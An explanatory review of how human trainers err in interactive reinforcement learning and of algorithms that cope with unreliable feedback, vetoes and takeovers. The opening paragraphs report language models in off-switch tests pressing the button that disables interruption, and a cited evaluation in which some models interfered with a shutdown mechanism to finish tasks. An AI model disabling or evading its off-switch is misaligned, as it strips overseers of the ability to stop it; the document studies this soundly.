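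Gallego tested language models on the off-switch grid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 planned its moves and rewrote its own instructions after every three attempts, but its weights did not change. When it saw only its rewards, it pressed the button and walked around the whisky, as Sarsa and the evolution strategy did. It pressed the button even when its instructions were fixed, so it had not learned to do this from experience. When it also received a warning each time it stepped on the button, it wrote itself a rule to avoid that cell and treat the interruption cell as safe. This solved the grid, but the rule covers only one button and would not stop the model from disabling a different kind of switch. The results for Gemini 3 Flash were less clear because it seldom pressed the button under any method.

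An agent can also score well on the off-switch grid by accident. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four language models on the grids with no training and no description of the goal. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored best on the off-switch grid, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption cell for an item to collect. It moved straight into the cell, and when the interruption stopped it, it concluded that it had collected the item.

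Other tests include a shutdown mechanism in a more realistic setting. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2026 evaluation by Schlatter and colleagues in which some leading models interfered with the mechanism while trying to finish a task.

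## How human trainers err

Every method described so far depends on a person reacting to the right actions at the right moments. Few researchers have checked how well people do this. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies from 2020 to 2025 in which people helped to train robots. The studies often measured how much feedback people gave, but only two measured whether it was correct. Ten of the 20 studies had fewer than 25 participants. Much of the useful evidence is older and comes from simple games.

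### Scores and advice on the same task

In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) asked 20 university students with no experience of machine learning to each train a Q-learning agent in Mountain Car for a single run. The researchers first explained the solution to all the students. Ten students then evaluated the agent's last action by pressing one key to agree, which added 1 to its reward, or another to disagree, which subtracted 1. The other ten advised the agent whether to accelerate left or right next, and it followed the advice. At each step, the students had about half a second to respond, and they could also do nothing.

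The best rule for this task is to keep accelerating in the direction the car is already moving, so the researchers could mark every response as right or wrong. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact averages:

| | Students who gave scores | Students who gave advice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 48.5% | 94.9% |
| Steps with a response | 26.9% | 47.3% |

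The difference in accuracy is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference in how often the students responded is less certain because each group had only ten people.

Yes-or-no labels that are right 48 percent of the time are no better than coin tosses, and an algorithm like Advise would learn almost nothing from them. The students had just heard the solution, though, and Bignold and colleagues suspect that many of them judged correctly but pressed the key too late, so that the label went to the next step. A late label is often wrong because an untrained agent seldom takes the same action twice in a row, whereas late advice on which action to take is usually still right in Mountain Car, because neighbouring states tend to require the same action.

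Suppose a student judges every action perfectly but always responds one step late, and the agent chooses at random among three actions, one of which is right. The label is correct only if the action the student judged and the action that receives the label are both right, which happens one time in nine, or both wrong, which happens four times in nine. The delay alone would therefore reduce the student's accuracy from 100 to 56 percent.

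The pattern of mistakes supports this explanation. Students who gave advice made most of their mistakes in the states where the best action switches direction, which is where late advice would fail. The mistakes in the scores had no obvious pattern. But the researchers did not test the effect of lateness separately, and scoring may also be harder because a scorer has to assess each action as it comes, while an adviser can follow a simple rule.

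### How late people are

Knox and Stone based TAMER's minimum delay of 0.2 seconds on a psychologist's measurements of how quickly people respond in visual searches. The upper limit of 0.6 seconds is more of a guess, and in their later grid experiments they assumed 0.15 to 0.4 seconds. If a robot chooses an action every 33 milliseconds, like the one trained with COACH, a score delayed by 0.2 to 0.6 seconds arrives 6 to 18 actions late.

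In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) simulated a trainer whose labels arrived on time in 30 percent of cases, one step late in 60 percent and two steps late in 10 percent. They found that even this short delay could make feedback do more harm than good if the algorithm treated every label as immediate.

### Encouragement and hints

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) studied what people try to communicate when they can only give scores. Its 18 participants taught Sophie, a simulated kitchen robot, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt with a penalty. The robot used Q-learning, and the kitchen had about 10,000 possible states.

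Participants could send a score between −1 and +1 at any time by dragging the mouse. If they clicked on an object first, the score was meant to apply to that object. The algorithm ignored which object they had clicked, and the researchers recorded it only to find out what people meant. All but one participant succeeded in teaching the task.

In a study by Thomaz and colleagues, an average of 69.8 percent of the scores participants gave a robot were positive. Most participants already gave more praise than punishment in the first quarter of training, when the robot was still doing badly, so its progress doesn't explain the imbalance. Some said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people may have stopped punishing the robot because it did not visibly react.

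Other studies also found that trainers tend to give more positive than negative feedback. The students who scored the Mountain Car agent gave positive scores 66 percent of the time on average, and none did so less than 57 percent of the time. Knox and Stone report that eight of their Tetris trainers gave more praise than punishment to agents that cleared fewer than ten lines per game.

The balance between praise and punishment can change with the agent, however. When Knox and Stone had people train agents with different discount factors on a grid, everyone whose agent optimized only for the next score gave more praise than punishment. With discount factors of 0.99 and above, most trainers gave more punishment than praise. One participant, whose agent had a discount factor of 0.9, said the robot hardly responded to the reward key and only the punishment key worked.

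Sophie's trainers also used rewards as hints. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it was still empty on the shelf. The robot had done nothing with it yet, so the trainers could only have meant "use this next". Najar and Chetouani would call this guidance. Eight participants gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object the robot had last used.

A trainer may reward an object to hint at what the robot should do next, but Q-learning credits the reward to the action the robot has just taken. If the robot has just put down the flour it needs, and the trainer rewards the bowl to suggest picking up the bowl, the robot learns that putting down the flour was a good move.

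### Silence, effort and attention

In the study by Thomaz and colleagues, the number of scores per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected people to give less feedback as the session went on. It averaged 0.77 over the whole session. Participants said they had come to realise their feedback was helping, even though the robot did not react at once. By contrast, most of TAMER's Tetris trainers stopped after a few games, when they saw no room for improvement. In both studies, the amount of feedback people gave seems to have depended on whether they thought it was still useful.

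Instructions also affect how often people give feedback. In the first experiment in *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) told people to press a key if a Tetris agent had made a good or bad move. The amount of feedback did not differ measurably between people who knew they were teaching the agent and people who thought they were commenting on a recording. In the second experiment, the instructions were to press a key "if you feel it is necessary" to reward or punish the agent, and people responded less often. An algorithm that interprets silence would therefore need different settings for the two experiments, although the task was the same.

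Knox and colleagues also tried to keep trainers engaged by making the agent play worse whenever their feedback dropped off. This seemed to get more feedback from the more successful trainers. But agents that always made the move they rated highest learned to play better than agents that were sometimes made to play badly. The extra feedback may have been about moves that no sensible agent would make, or the trainers' frustration may have made it less accurate.

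Another way to get more feedback is to ask for it. Coroiu and colleagues compared prompted and voluntary feedback in a virtual-reality workshop, where 44 people sorted objects while a humanoid robot carried crates past them and two other robots. The participants gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to say whether the robot had kept enough distance. One group could answer whenever they liked, and the other had to answer after every third crate:

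| | Prompted | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 23 |
| Average number of answers | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Positive answers | 93% | 78% |

Prompting people for feedback produced more answers with no measurable increase in mental effort, but voluntary answers corresponded much more closely to the feelings of safety people reported in a questionnaire afterwards. Each prompt came just after the robot had completed a delivery, so people may have judged that success and overlooked an earlier uncomfortable moment. The wording may also have encouraged positive answers, because the robot always stopped before a collision and so had literally always kept "sufficient distance". When feedback is voluntary, however, people may not give any. Four other participants never answered during the session, and the researchers left them out of the analysis.

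Frequent questions can wear people out. Bignold and colleagues cite a study in which people answering a stream of questions from an agent said they "turn their brain off". Metz and colleagues include exhaustion, along with the trainer's knowledge, in their formal description of the conditions under which a person gives feedback.

These experiments provide little evidence about long periods of supervision. The virtual-reality sessions lasted at most 15 minutes, whereas the people who vetoed actions in Atari games had to watch every frame for 4.5 hours.

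### What the trainer does not know

A trainer can be attentive and quick and still be wrong about the task. The simulated trainer in *DQN-TAMER* praised every step that brought the agent closer to the goal, counting rows and columns and ignoring walls. On the lava grid, a trainer following this rule would praise the agent for moving right from b1 into the lava, because that reduces the distance to the goal from three steps to two. The correct move is up, but the trainer would punish it because it increases the distance to four. A person who had not noticed the lava would make the same mistake.

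How often people are wrong depends on the question. In an experiment from *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), people checked whether a system had correctly located human faces. The researchers excluded only 4 of 111 participants for scoring below 75 percent on either the system's correct answers or its errors.

Training an agent to play Tetris is much harder. Of the 79 people in the second experiment by Knox and colleagues, 23 trained an agent that cleared at most one line per game, while 47 trained one that cleared more than 100. Only two had an agent that cleared between 5 and 20. The experiment doesn't show how much of this difference was due to the trainers' knowledge of Tetris, since a few bad labels early on may also have caused an agent to learn to play badly.

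People can also disagree about the same behaviour. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated the same recordings of an agent, and their ratings varied from person to person. An algorithm that treats one person's "good" as equal to another's will sometimes score a performance higher only because its rater was more generous.

### Sensible feedback that the algorithm misreads

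Arguably, not all of this is error, since many of the trainers were teaching sensibly. The people who rewarded the empty bowl had useful information for the robot and no other way to give it. Many of them stopped giving rewards for particular objects when they noticed that these rewards had no special effect. In the dog experiment, people judged the same step differently depending on how the dog had behaved before, as a good teacher might with a beginner and an expert.

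The same feedback can be right for one algorithm and wrong for another. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, accurate reports of immediate reward suited Q-learning but misled TAMER.

The objection is convincing for scores. The 48 percent in the Mountain Car study measures the students and the algorithm together, so it is weak evidence that people are bad judges. The objection is less convincing for lapses of attention. Four people in the virtual-reality study gave no feedback at all, so there was nothing to misread. Even where the objection holds, the agent is no safer. An algorithm that misreads a hint will misread it every time the trainer gives it, which affects the agent as if the trainer had repeated a mistake.

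### Why more feedback corrects only some errors

Suppose an action deserves a score of h, and each score the trainer gives is

h + b + random error

Here b is a systematic error, the same every time, and the random errors are independent, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. If the agent averages n scores, the expected squared error of the average is

b² + σ²/n

More scores reduce the second term but not the first. With b = 0.3 and σ = 1, the result is:

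| Number of scores | Random part, σ²/n | Systematic part, b² | Typical error (square root of the sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Yes-or-no labels behave the same way. If each label is right 80 percent of the time and the mistakes are independent, the majority of five labels is wrong about 6 percent of the time, and the majority of 21 is wrong about 0.1 percent of the time. But if the trainer believes that every step towards the goal is good, all 21 labels for stepping into the lava from b1 will be wrong, and the agent will be more confident in them than in a single label.

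Many real errors fall between these extremes, because people tend to repeat their mistakes. If the errors in any two scores have a correlation of ρ, the random part becomes

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If n scores each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average never falls below ρσ², however large n is. With a correlation of 0.1, averaging any number of scores is no more precise than averaging ten independent ones.

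Slips of the finger are mostly random, while misunderstanding the task and habitually rewarding an object before the agent uses it are systematic errors. Generosity is also systematic, but it does no harm in algorithms that only compare actions, as long as the trainer is equally generous to all of them. Delayed feedback can produce either kind of error. If the agent acts at random, late scores are assigned to unrelated actions and much of the error cancels out. In Mountain Car, however, late advice is wrong at the same turning points on every run, so advice that is 95 percent accurate on average can still be usually wrong in a few states.

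### Missed vetoes

If a trainer scores an action 120 times and gets 1 percent of the scores wrong, the agent receives about one wrong score and 119 right ones, so the mistake has little effect. But if a trainer fails to veto 1 percent of catastrophic actions, about one in 120 gets through and causes damage that the other 119 vetoes cannot undo.

If the trainer misses a share m of the catastrophic actions, independently each time, and the agent attempts n of them, the chance that at least one gets through is

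1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

For m = 0.01 and n = 120, this is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70 percent. An agent can easily make that many attempts, since 120 is the number of catastrophic examples that the Pong blocker needed for its training. Other values give these results:

| Share of catastrophic actions missed | 10 attempts | 120 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.8% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 70% | almost 100% |
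| 0.1% | 1% | 11% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 10% |

To keep the chance below 1 percent over 120 attempts, the trainer could miss no more than about one catastrophic action in 12,000.

Silence is also more dangerous when feedback serves as a safety signal, because an action goes ahead unless someone objects. The students who gave advice in Mountain Car said nothing on about half of the steps, which was harmless, and nobody had asked them to respond every time. A trainer who watched for catastrophes in the same way would fail to stop many of them.

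The calculation assumes that misses are independent, and the result can be better or worse if they are not. Suppose a trainer is fully alert in 99 sessions out of 100 and asleep throughout the other. The average miss rate is still 1 percent, but the chance of an accident in any given session falls from 70 percent to 1 percent. In the bad session, all 120 catastrophic actions get through. A trainer who never recognises one particular kind of danger could also have an average miss rate of 1 percent, but every action of that kind would get through. If the agent is penalised for the dangers the trainer does recognise, it may take actions of the unrecognised kind more often.

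### Needless vetoes

A trainer can miss fewer catastrophes by vetoing whenever there is any doubt, but this blocks more harmless actions. The rarer catastrophic actions are, the more needless vetoes such a trainer makes for each justified one. Early in the Pong experiment, one proposed action in 166 was catastrophic, so a trainer who wrongly vetoed 1 percent of the harmless ones would have made fewer than two needless vetoes for every justified one. At the later rate of one in 100,000, the same trainer would have made about 1,000.

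A few random vetoes may do little harm. If the trainer blocks one harmless move in ten on the lava grid, and the agent can try again, the six-move route to the goal takes an average of 6.7 attempts. The harm is much greater if the program stores every veto and keeps enforcing it, because one mistake can then block a useful move permanently.

A trainer who is consistently too cautious can make the task impossible. Suppose the trainer is nervous about the lava at c1 and vetoes every step into column c, including steps into cells well above the lava. Every route from the start to the goal crosses that column, so the agent never touches the lava but never reaches the goal either. A blocker trained on these vetoes would keep stopping the agent after the trainer left.

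## Learning from trainers who may be wrong

Advise takes the trainer's accuracy as a fixed number supplied by a programmer. An algorithm that estimates this accuracy needs something to compare the feedback with, such as the task's reward, a few labels known to be correct, or other people's judgements.

### Checking feedback against the reward

A person who doesn't know how far a robot arm can bend may give good feedback in most positions and bad feedback near its joint limits. A single accuracy figure would be too low for most positions and too high near the limits. In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz present REPaIR (Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources), an algorithm that avoids this problem by estimating trust separately for each state and action.

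After each run, the program adds up the reward. For every combination of state, action and feedback, it stores the highest total of any run that contained it, here called "best". It then calculates

trust in praise = (best − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

trust in punishment = 1 − (best − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

where "highest" and "lowest" are the extremes of all the stored totals. The program keeps feedback if trust is above an upper threshold, reverses it if trust is below a lower one, and discards it in between.

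Suppose a trainer on the lava grid misses the lava and praises the move right from b1. Every run with that move ends at −200. Once the agent has also had a better run, trust in the praise is 0, and the program treats the praise as punishment. A trainer who is always wrong can therefore be as useful as one who is always right, but the program can correct the praise only after the agent has fallen into the lava.

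Judging a move by its best run is unreliable when the move is dangerous only some of the time. If the floor at c2 is slippery, a careful trainer will punish the step from b2 to c2. But once one run across c2 reaches the goal, that step has the highest possible total. Trust in the punishment then drops to 0 and stays there, however often the agent later slides into the lava, and REPaIR passes the punishment on to the agent as praise.

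Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested REPaIR on a simulated task in which an agent had to put four objects in one bin and two in another. A program gave feedback that was correct in some states and wrong in the rest. They added REPaIR to Advise and to two methods from TAMER+RL, and compared each combination with the original method at ten different levels of assumed trust. The table shows how many of the ten settings REPaIR significantly beat, and how many significantly beat it:

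| States with correct feedback | Advise | Bias on the choice of action | All-or-nothing switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 beaten, 4 lost to | 7 beaten, 2 lost to | 7 beaten, 2 lost to |
| 20% | 6 beaten, 0 lost to | 7 beaten, 1 lost to | 7 beaten, 2 lost to |
| 40% | 10 beaten, 0 lost to | 10 beaten, 0 lost to | 8 beaten, 0 lost to |
| 60% | 5 beaten, 3 lost to | 3 beaten, 4 lost to | 0 beaten, 4 lost to |
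| 80% | 5 beaten, 2 lost to | 3 beaten, 3 lost to | 0 beaten, 4 lost to |
| 100% | 6 beaten, 3 lost to | 1 beaten, 6 lost to | 3 beaten, 5 lost to |

REPaIR helped most when the feedback was wrong in more than half of the states. With a mostly reliable trainer, it still tended to help Advise but often made the other two methods worse.

REPaIR was also tested on a real robot arm that had to find and grasp a cup. The feedback came from a camera system, and the gripper completely blocked its view of the cup in a quarter of the positions. REPaIR did slightly better than Advise, but with five runs per method the difference was not statistically significant.

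### Advice that is wrong every time

Scherf, Turan and Koert, in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, look for three signs of bad advice about which action to take. One is the best total reward from following it, as in REPaIR. Another is inconsistency. If n of the last N pieces of advice in a state recommended the same action, the consistency score for that action is

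max(0, (n/N − 0.5) / 0.5)

so nine out of ten gives 0.8, and five out of ten gives 0. The remaining sign is hesitation, which the program measures from the trainer's response time and facial movements. Trust in the advice is the lowest of the three scores. The agent also becomes more confident in its own policy over time, so it gradually stops listening.

The first test of the method used a small grid with fire and a program as the adviser. The advice was correct in every cell but one. When the wrong advice in that cell varied at random, an agent that checked consistency and reward learned faster than both an agent without advice and a comparison agent that trusted all advice equally and reduced that trust over time. When the adviser always said "up" in that cell, the consistency check did not detect the error. The agent then did no better than the comparison agent, and both learned more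 slowly than an agent without advice.

With simulated signs of hesitation that were misleading 5 percent of the time, the agent regained its advantage over one without advice. But when half of the wrong advice came with signs of confidence, it again learned more slowly than the agent without advice.

In one experiment, 28 people helped a robot sort blue and orange objects into boxes with matching labels. The correct rule was to sort by weight, which only the robot could measure. The participants gave useful advice about approaching and grasping the objects but were often wrong about which box to use. Using their recorded advice, an agent that checked consistency and reward learned significantly faster than the comparison agent or an agent without advice.

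Response times were a less reliable sign. When participants were not told whether the robot had sorted correctly, they took a median of 1.60 seconds to choose a box, which they often got wrong, and 1.81 seconds to give other advice. They were presumably quicker to choose a box because they were sure of their choice. In another task, they knew that weight mattered but had to guess it for unfamiliar objects, which took them 2.56 seconds, compared with 1.17 seconds for familiar ones. Response times can therefore help detect doubt, but not mistakes made with confidence. Facial movements did not clearly separate certain from uncertain advice, and the software worked so poorly on beards that the researchers left seven participants out of that analysis.

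### Filtering labels without a reward

Li, Das and Taylor (2024), in *CANDERE-COACH*, deal with an agent that has no reward from the environment, only "right" and "wrong" labels. They first train a classifier on a small set of labels known to be correct. It learns to predict the label for each state and action, and its loss on a new label is

loss = −log(the probability it gave to that label)

If the classifier gives a move a 90 percent chance of being right, the label "right" has a loss of 0.11 and "wrong" has a loss of 2.30. The program sorts each batch of labels by loss. With an expected error rate of 30 percent, it keeps the 70 percent of labels with the lowest loss. Of the remaining 30 percent, it reverses some of the labels with the highest loss and drops the others. The program then trains the agent's policy and the classifier on the filtered batch.

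In three simulated tasks, including balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, agents using the filter learned successfully with up to 40 percent of the labels wrong. They significantly outperformed agents trained with Deep COACH, a version of COACH for deep networks. In the pole task, though, Deep COACH agents also learned with 40 percent of the labels wrong when the number of labels was unlimited, because correct labels still outnumbered wrong ones. The filter is therefore most useful when labels are scarce.

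A program gave all the labels and randomly flipped some of them at a rate the algorithm knew in advance. A related thesis, *CANOR COACH* (Li, 2024), raised the rate to 45 percent in the pole task and added a way to estimate the rate from the labels.

Random flips are easier to filter out than a trainer's consistent mistakes. On the lava grid, suppose the trainer praises every step towards the goal, even one into the lava, and the trusted labels don't include a step into the lava. The classifier learns that steps towards the goal are right, so praise for stepping into the lava has a low loss and passes the filter. If a more careful trainer labels the same step "wrong", that label has a high loss, and the program may reverse it.

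### Takeovers at inconsistent moments

A trainer can recognise the same mistake correctly each time and still respond to it at different moments. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 100 videos of a robot failing at various tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would have taken over. More than half of their interventions differed in timing by more than 10 frames, or a third of a second at 30 frames per second. For the less consistent operator, 39 percent differed by 20 to 50 frames and 13 percent by more than 100. The timing varied even though the operators knew how each video ended after the first viewing.

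The timing of a takeover matters for methods such as RLIF, which penalises the action just before it. If a robot acts ten times a second, a takeover that comes a third of a second earlier or later moves the penalty by about three actions, so the same action is penalised in some runs and not in others.

GAINS gives a reward of 10 for completing the task and −1 for the action before a takeover. In simulation, it also gives −1 for a safety violation, such as moving too fast or leaving the workspace. GAINS learns a distribution of returns for each action, whereas most algorithms would learn only the average. Two networks each estimate 25 points of this distribution, from the poorest outcomes to the best. After each step, the program pools the networks' estimates for the next state, drops the highest, discounts the rest and adds the new reward to each. It then adjusts the networks towards the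 results. Dropping the highest estimates counters a tendency to overrate actions, which can make a robot return to states where a person has repeatedly corrected it.

To choose an action, the program draws several candidates from the policy and compares them by their poorer outcomes. It averages only the lower part of each distribution, such as the worst half, and picks the action with the highest result. For example:

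| Action | Average of all outcomes | Average of the worst half | Average of the worst 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push fast: returns 9 in 70% of runs and −1 in 30% | 6.0 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| Push slowly: always returns 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

An agent that uses the full average pushes fast, and one that considers only the worst half pushes slowly. One that considers the worst 90 percent is hardly cautious and also pushes fast. In the experiments, using the worst 90 percent worked less well than using the worst 50 or 70 percent, and using only the worst 10 percent slowed learning.

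Zhang and colleagues tested GAINS on four simulated tasks and two real ones. On the longest simulated task, arranging boxes, it succeeded 94 percent of the time, and they report improvements of 44 percent over RLIF and 67 percent over HIL-SERL. The policy it learned there had no safety violations. It also clearly outperformed the other methods at straightening a rope. On two easier tasks, a method that imitates the better corrections did about as well and learned faster.

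When the researchers disturbed the robot during the simulated tasks, for instance by pulling its gripper away from a cabinet handle, GAINS recovered and finished the task in 80.3 percent of trials on average, which they report is 43 percent better than HIL-SERL. On the real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, it succeeded over 90 percent of the time within 35 to 60 minutes.

Removing parts of the method on the box task showed what each contributed. Without the cautious choice of action, success fell by 13.4 percent and there were 28 more safety violations during training. Replacing the distribution with a single average also clearly reduced success. The largest drop reported as a number, 30.7 percent, came from undoing a change that lets the networks learn more strongly from the large reward for success. That change addresses rare rewards more than inconsistent people. Undoing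 it also reduced safety violations, because the robot acted more conservatively and made less progress.

In the simulated tasks, people decided when to intervene, but trained programs supplied the corrections. For the box and rope tasks, the researchers had trained those programs with GAINS itself. All the methods received corrections from the same programs, but those corrections may have suited GAINS best. Zhang and colleagues also did not compare consistent and inconsistent timing directly, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from handling late takeovers.

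The cautious choice offers limited protection against rare disasters. If an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a terrible outcome, that outcome makes up 1/500 of the worst half. This doubles its weight in the decision, which is still far too little for something a trainer would never accept.

### More people, and the mistakes they share

If five independent judges are each right 80 percent of the time, their majority vote is right 94 percent of the time. Five independent labels from one such judge give the same accuracy. Voting doesn't help if none of the five judges has noticed the lava.

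A group led by Axel Abels has studied how far other people's judgements can make up for one person's errors. Axel Abels is not the David Abel who worked on vetoes. In *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), they consider N equally good advisers. Each has an average squared error of a, and c measures how far any two of them err in the same direction. The squared error of their average is then

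(a − c)/N + c

As with correlated scores from one person, more advisers reduce the first term but not the second. If the advisers come from separate groups, each group has its own shared error, and these partly cancel out. With a = 1 and c = 0.5 within each group, and no correlation between groups, the best weighted average has these errors:

| Advisers | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Five from one group | 0.60 |
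| Ten from one group | 0.55 |
| Twenty from one group | 0.53 |
| Five from each of two groups | 0.30 |

Adding five people from a different background helps much more than adding fifteen from the same one.

Letting any one person veto an action is safer than requiring a majority vote. Suppose two people watch an agent and each independently misses 1 percent of catastrophic actions. Both will miss the same catastrophic action once in 10,000 times. Over 120 catastrophic attempts, the chance that at least one gets through falls from 70 percent with one person to 1.2 percent with two. However, a second person also adds needless vetoes, and doesn't improve safety if they overlook the same dangers as the first.

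### Learning whom to follow

When advisers differ in quality, a simple average gives the worst as much weight as the best. Abels and colleagues study how to weight advisers in a contextual bandit, a decision problem with only one step. The learner repeatedly picks one of several options, such as a treatment for a patient, and sees the reward for only that option. "Contextual" means that the best option depends on the case, here the patient.

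Each adviser estimates the reward of every option. Older algorithms such as EXP4 increasingly follow the adviser whose advice has paid off best, so they can't do better than that adviser. The method by Abels and colleagues, Meta-CMAB, combines all the estimates:

predicted reward = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N

Here x₁ is the first adviser's estimate for an option and w₁ is that adviser's weight. The program fits the weights to past rewards by regression. An adviser whose estimates are unrelated to the rewards gets a weight near zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight. If the weights are 0.7 and −0.4, an option rated 0.9 by the first adviser and 0.2 by the second has a predicted reward of 0.55. An option rated 0.6 and 0.9 has a predicted reward of 0.06, because a high estimate from the second adviser lowers the prediction.

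In simulations, the method worked with good advisers and with strongly biased ones. In tests with similarly reliable advisers, it failed only when all the advice was random. As the formula predicts, it did less well when the advisers formed two groups and those within each group made the same errors. After about 100 decisions, it did better on average than the best single adviser.

Abels and colleagues also used existing answers from online workers, in groups of four. Meta-CMAB did best at telling real smiles from fake ones and at judging whether web pages were relevant to a topic. For rating emotions in pictures, where the workers were similarly reliable, a simple average did slightly better. The correct answer was often missing from the smile and web page data, so the researchers used a fifth worker's answer in its place. In those cases, wrong answers caused by a bias all five workers shared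 would have counted as correct.

Another option is to let advisers say how confident they are and weight their votes accordingly. Abels and colleagues found in earlier work that this weighting quickly becomes less effective if the stated confidence is inaccurate. Meta-CMAB avoids the problem by learning the weights from results.

A single weight per adviser is not enough if people are good at different things. A heart specialist may deserve a high weight for one patient and a low one for the next. *Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* (Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that starts with one set of weights for all cases. It then tries different ways to divide the cases into two groups, for example by whether the symptoms involve the heart. For each division, it learns separate weights for the two groups and estimates from past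 decisions how much reward those weights would have earned. It keeps a division only if the estimated total is higher than without it, then tries to divide each group further.

Every division leaves less data for each set of weights. The loss from learning typically grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so splitting T decisions in half without need changes it from √T to

√(T/2) + √(T/2) = √2 × √T

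which is about 41 percent more.

In simulations with 1,000 decisions, each adviser was honest about some kinds of cases and deliberately misleading about others. A method with one weight per adviser learned nothing useful. Expertise trees did best among the methods that had to discover the areas of expertise. These methods all did worse with more areas to find or more irrelevant features, but irrelevant features hurt the trees least. When the advisers were equally reliable in all cases, the trees did almost as well as the simpler method.

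### From one decision to a long task

These methods rely on a reward that comes right after each decision and reflects only that decision. On the lava grid, the reward for reaching the goal comes after at least six moves, and the program can't determine which piece of advice led to it. REPaIR uses the total reward for the whole run, so a pointless detour gets the same credit as the steps needed to reach the goal.

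In a bandit, the agent's choice has no effect on the next case, but on the grid, following bad advice takes the agent to a different cell, where the advisers may be more or less reliable. The agent therefore collects most of its evidence about the advisers in cells that their earlier advice led it to.

The most dangerous difference between Meta-CMAB's setting and safety-critical learning is in exploration. The best version of Meta-CMAB favours options on which the advisers agree or disagree in unusual ways, because it learns most from those. This is sensible when a mistake loses only one reward. But if one trainer suddenly objects to a move the others accept, the disagreement may be a sign of danger and a reason to stop.

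### Asking a crowd about uncertain moves

*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) applies the idea to tasks with many steps. It extends Advise to several trainers and estimates each one's accuracy, C. The program starts from the policy the agent has learned from the environment's reward. It uses the trainers' labels to estimate which actions are best, then uses those estimates to work out how often each trainer is right. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

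They used four simulated trainers with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. If the program knows these values, a "right" label from each trainer multiplies the odds that an action is right by C / (1 − C), and a "wrong" label divides them by the same amount. Suppose the most accurate trainer says "right" and the other three say "wrong". Starting from even odds, the result is

9 × (1/4) × (1/1.5) × (0.7/0.3) = 3.5

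The action is probably right, although three trainers called it wrong and only one called it right. The least accurate trainer is wrong more often than right, so a "wrong" from that trainer is evidence for the action.

In a small version of Pac-Man with one trainer, agents that assumed the trainer's accuracy was 0.8 did poorly when the true value was different. Agents that estimated the accuracy did well at every level from 0.2 to 0.8, and agents that knew the true value did better still.

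To save the trainers' time, the program asks for labels only on some of the moves from each run. It picks those where it is least certain whether the agent's action was the best one. The researchers tested this on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, whose blood sugar the agent had to control with insulin. The figures show how much of the time blood sugar stayed in the healthy range during training:

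| Simulated patient | No feedback | Feedback on random moves | Feedback on uncertain moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Choosing the moves also helped on grids where every successful route had to pass through a few narrow gaps. It made little difference in Taxi, where many routes were good. All the trainers were computer programs.

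A confident agent rarely queries its trainers, even when its confidence is misplaced. If it has learned from the reward that the short route across c2 is best, it will query them about other moves, and they will have no chance to mention a danger they noticed at c2.

### A wrong trainer or a different goal

Without an outside reference, an algorithm may have no way to tell who is wrong. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, show why for trainers who compare recorded runs. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, learns a reward R for each run and a trust value t for each trainer, which can be negative. The probability that a trainer prefers run 1 to run 2 is

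σ(t × [R(run 1) − R(run 2)])

where σ again turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose run 1 is worth 2 more than run 2 and a trainer has a trust value of 1. The probability is σ(2), or 88 percent. If run 1 is worth 2 less and the trust value is −1, the probability is also σ(2). Reversing the reward and every trust value therefore leaves all the predictions unchanged. The same comparisons could come from reliable trainers who want the agent to reach the goal or from contrary ones who want it to stay away, and more comparisons of the same kind won't settle the question.

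TriTrust-PBRL follows the majority of trainers. The learned reward starts at zero and all trainers start with equal weight, so the larger group determines the reward's direction. In synthetic tests where reliable trainers outnumbered contrary ones, the method found the right direction about 99 percent of the time. In simulated control tasks, it also produced better policies than a method that kept all trainers' weights equal.

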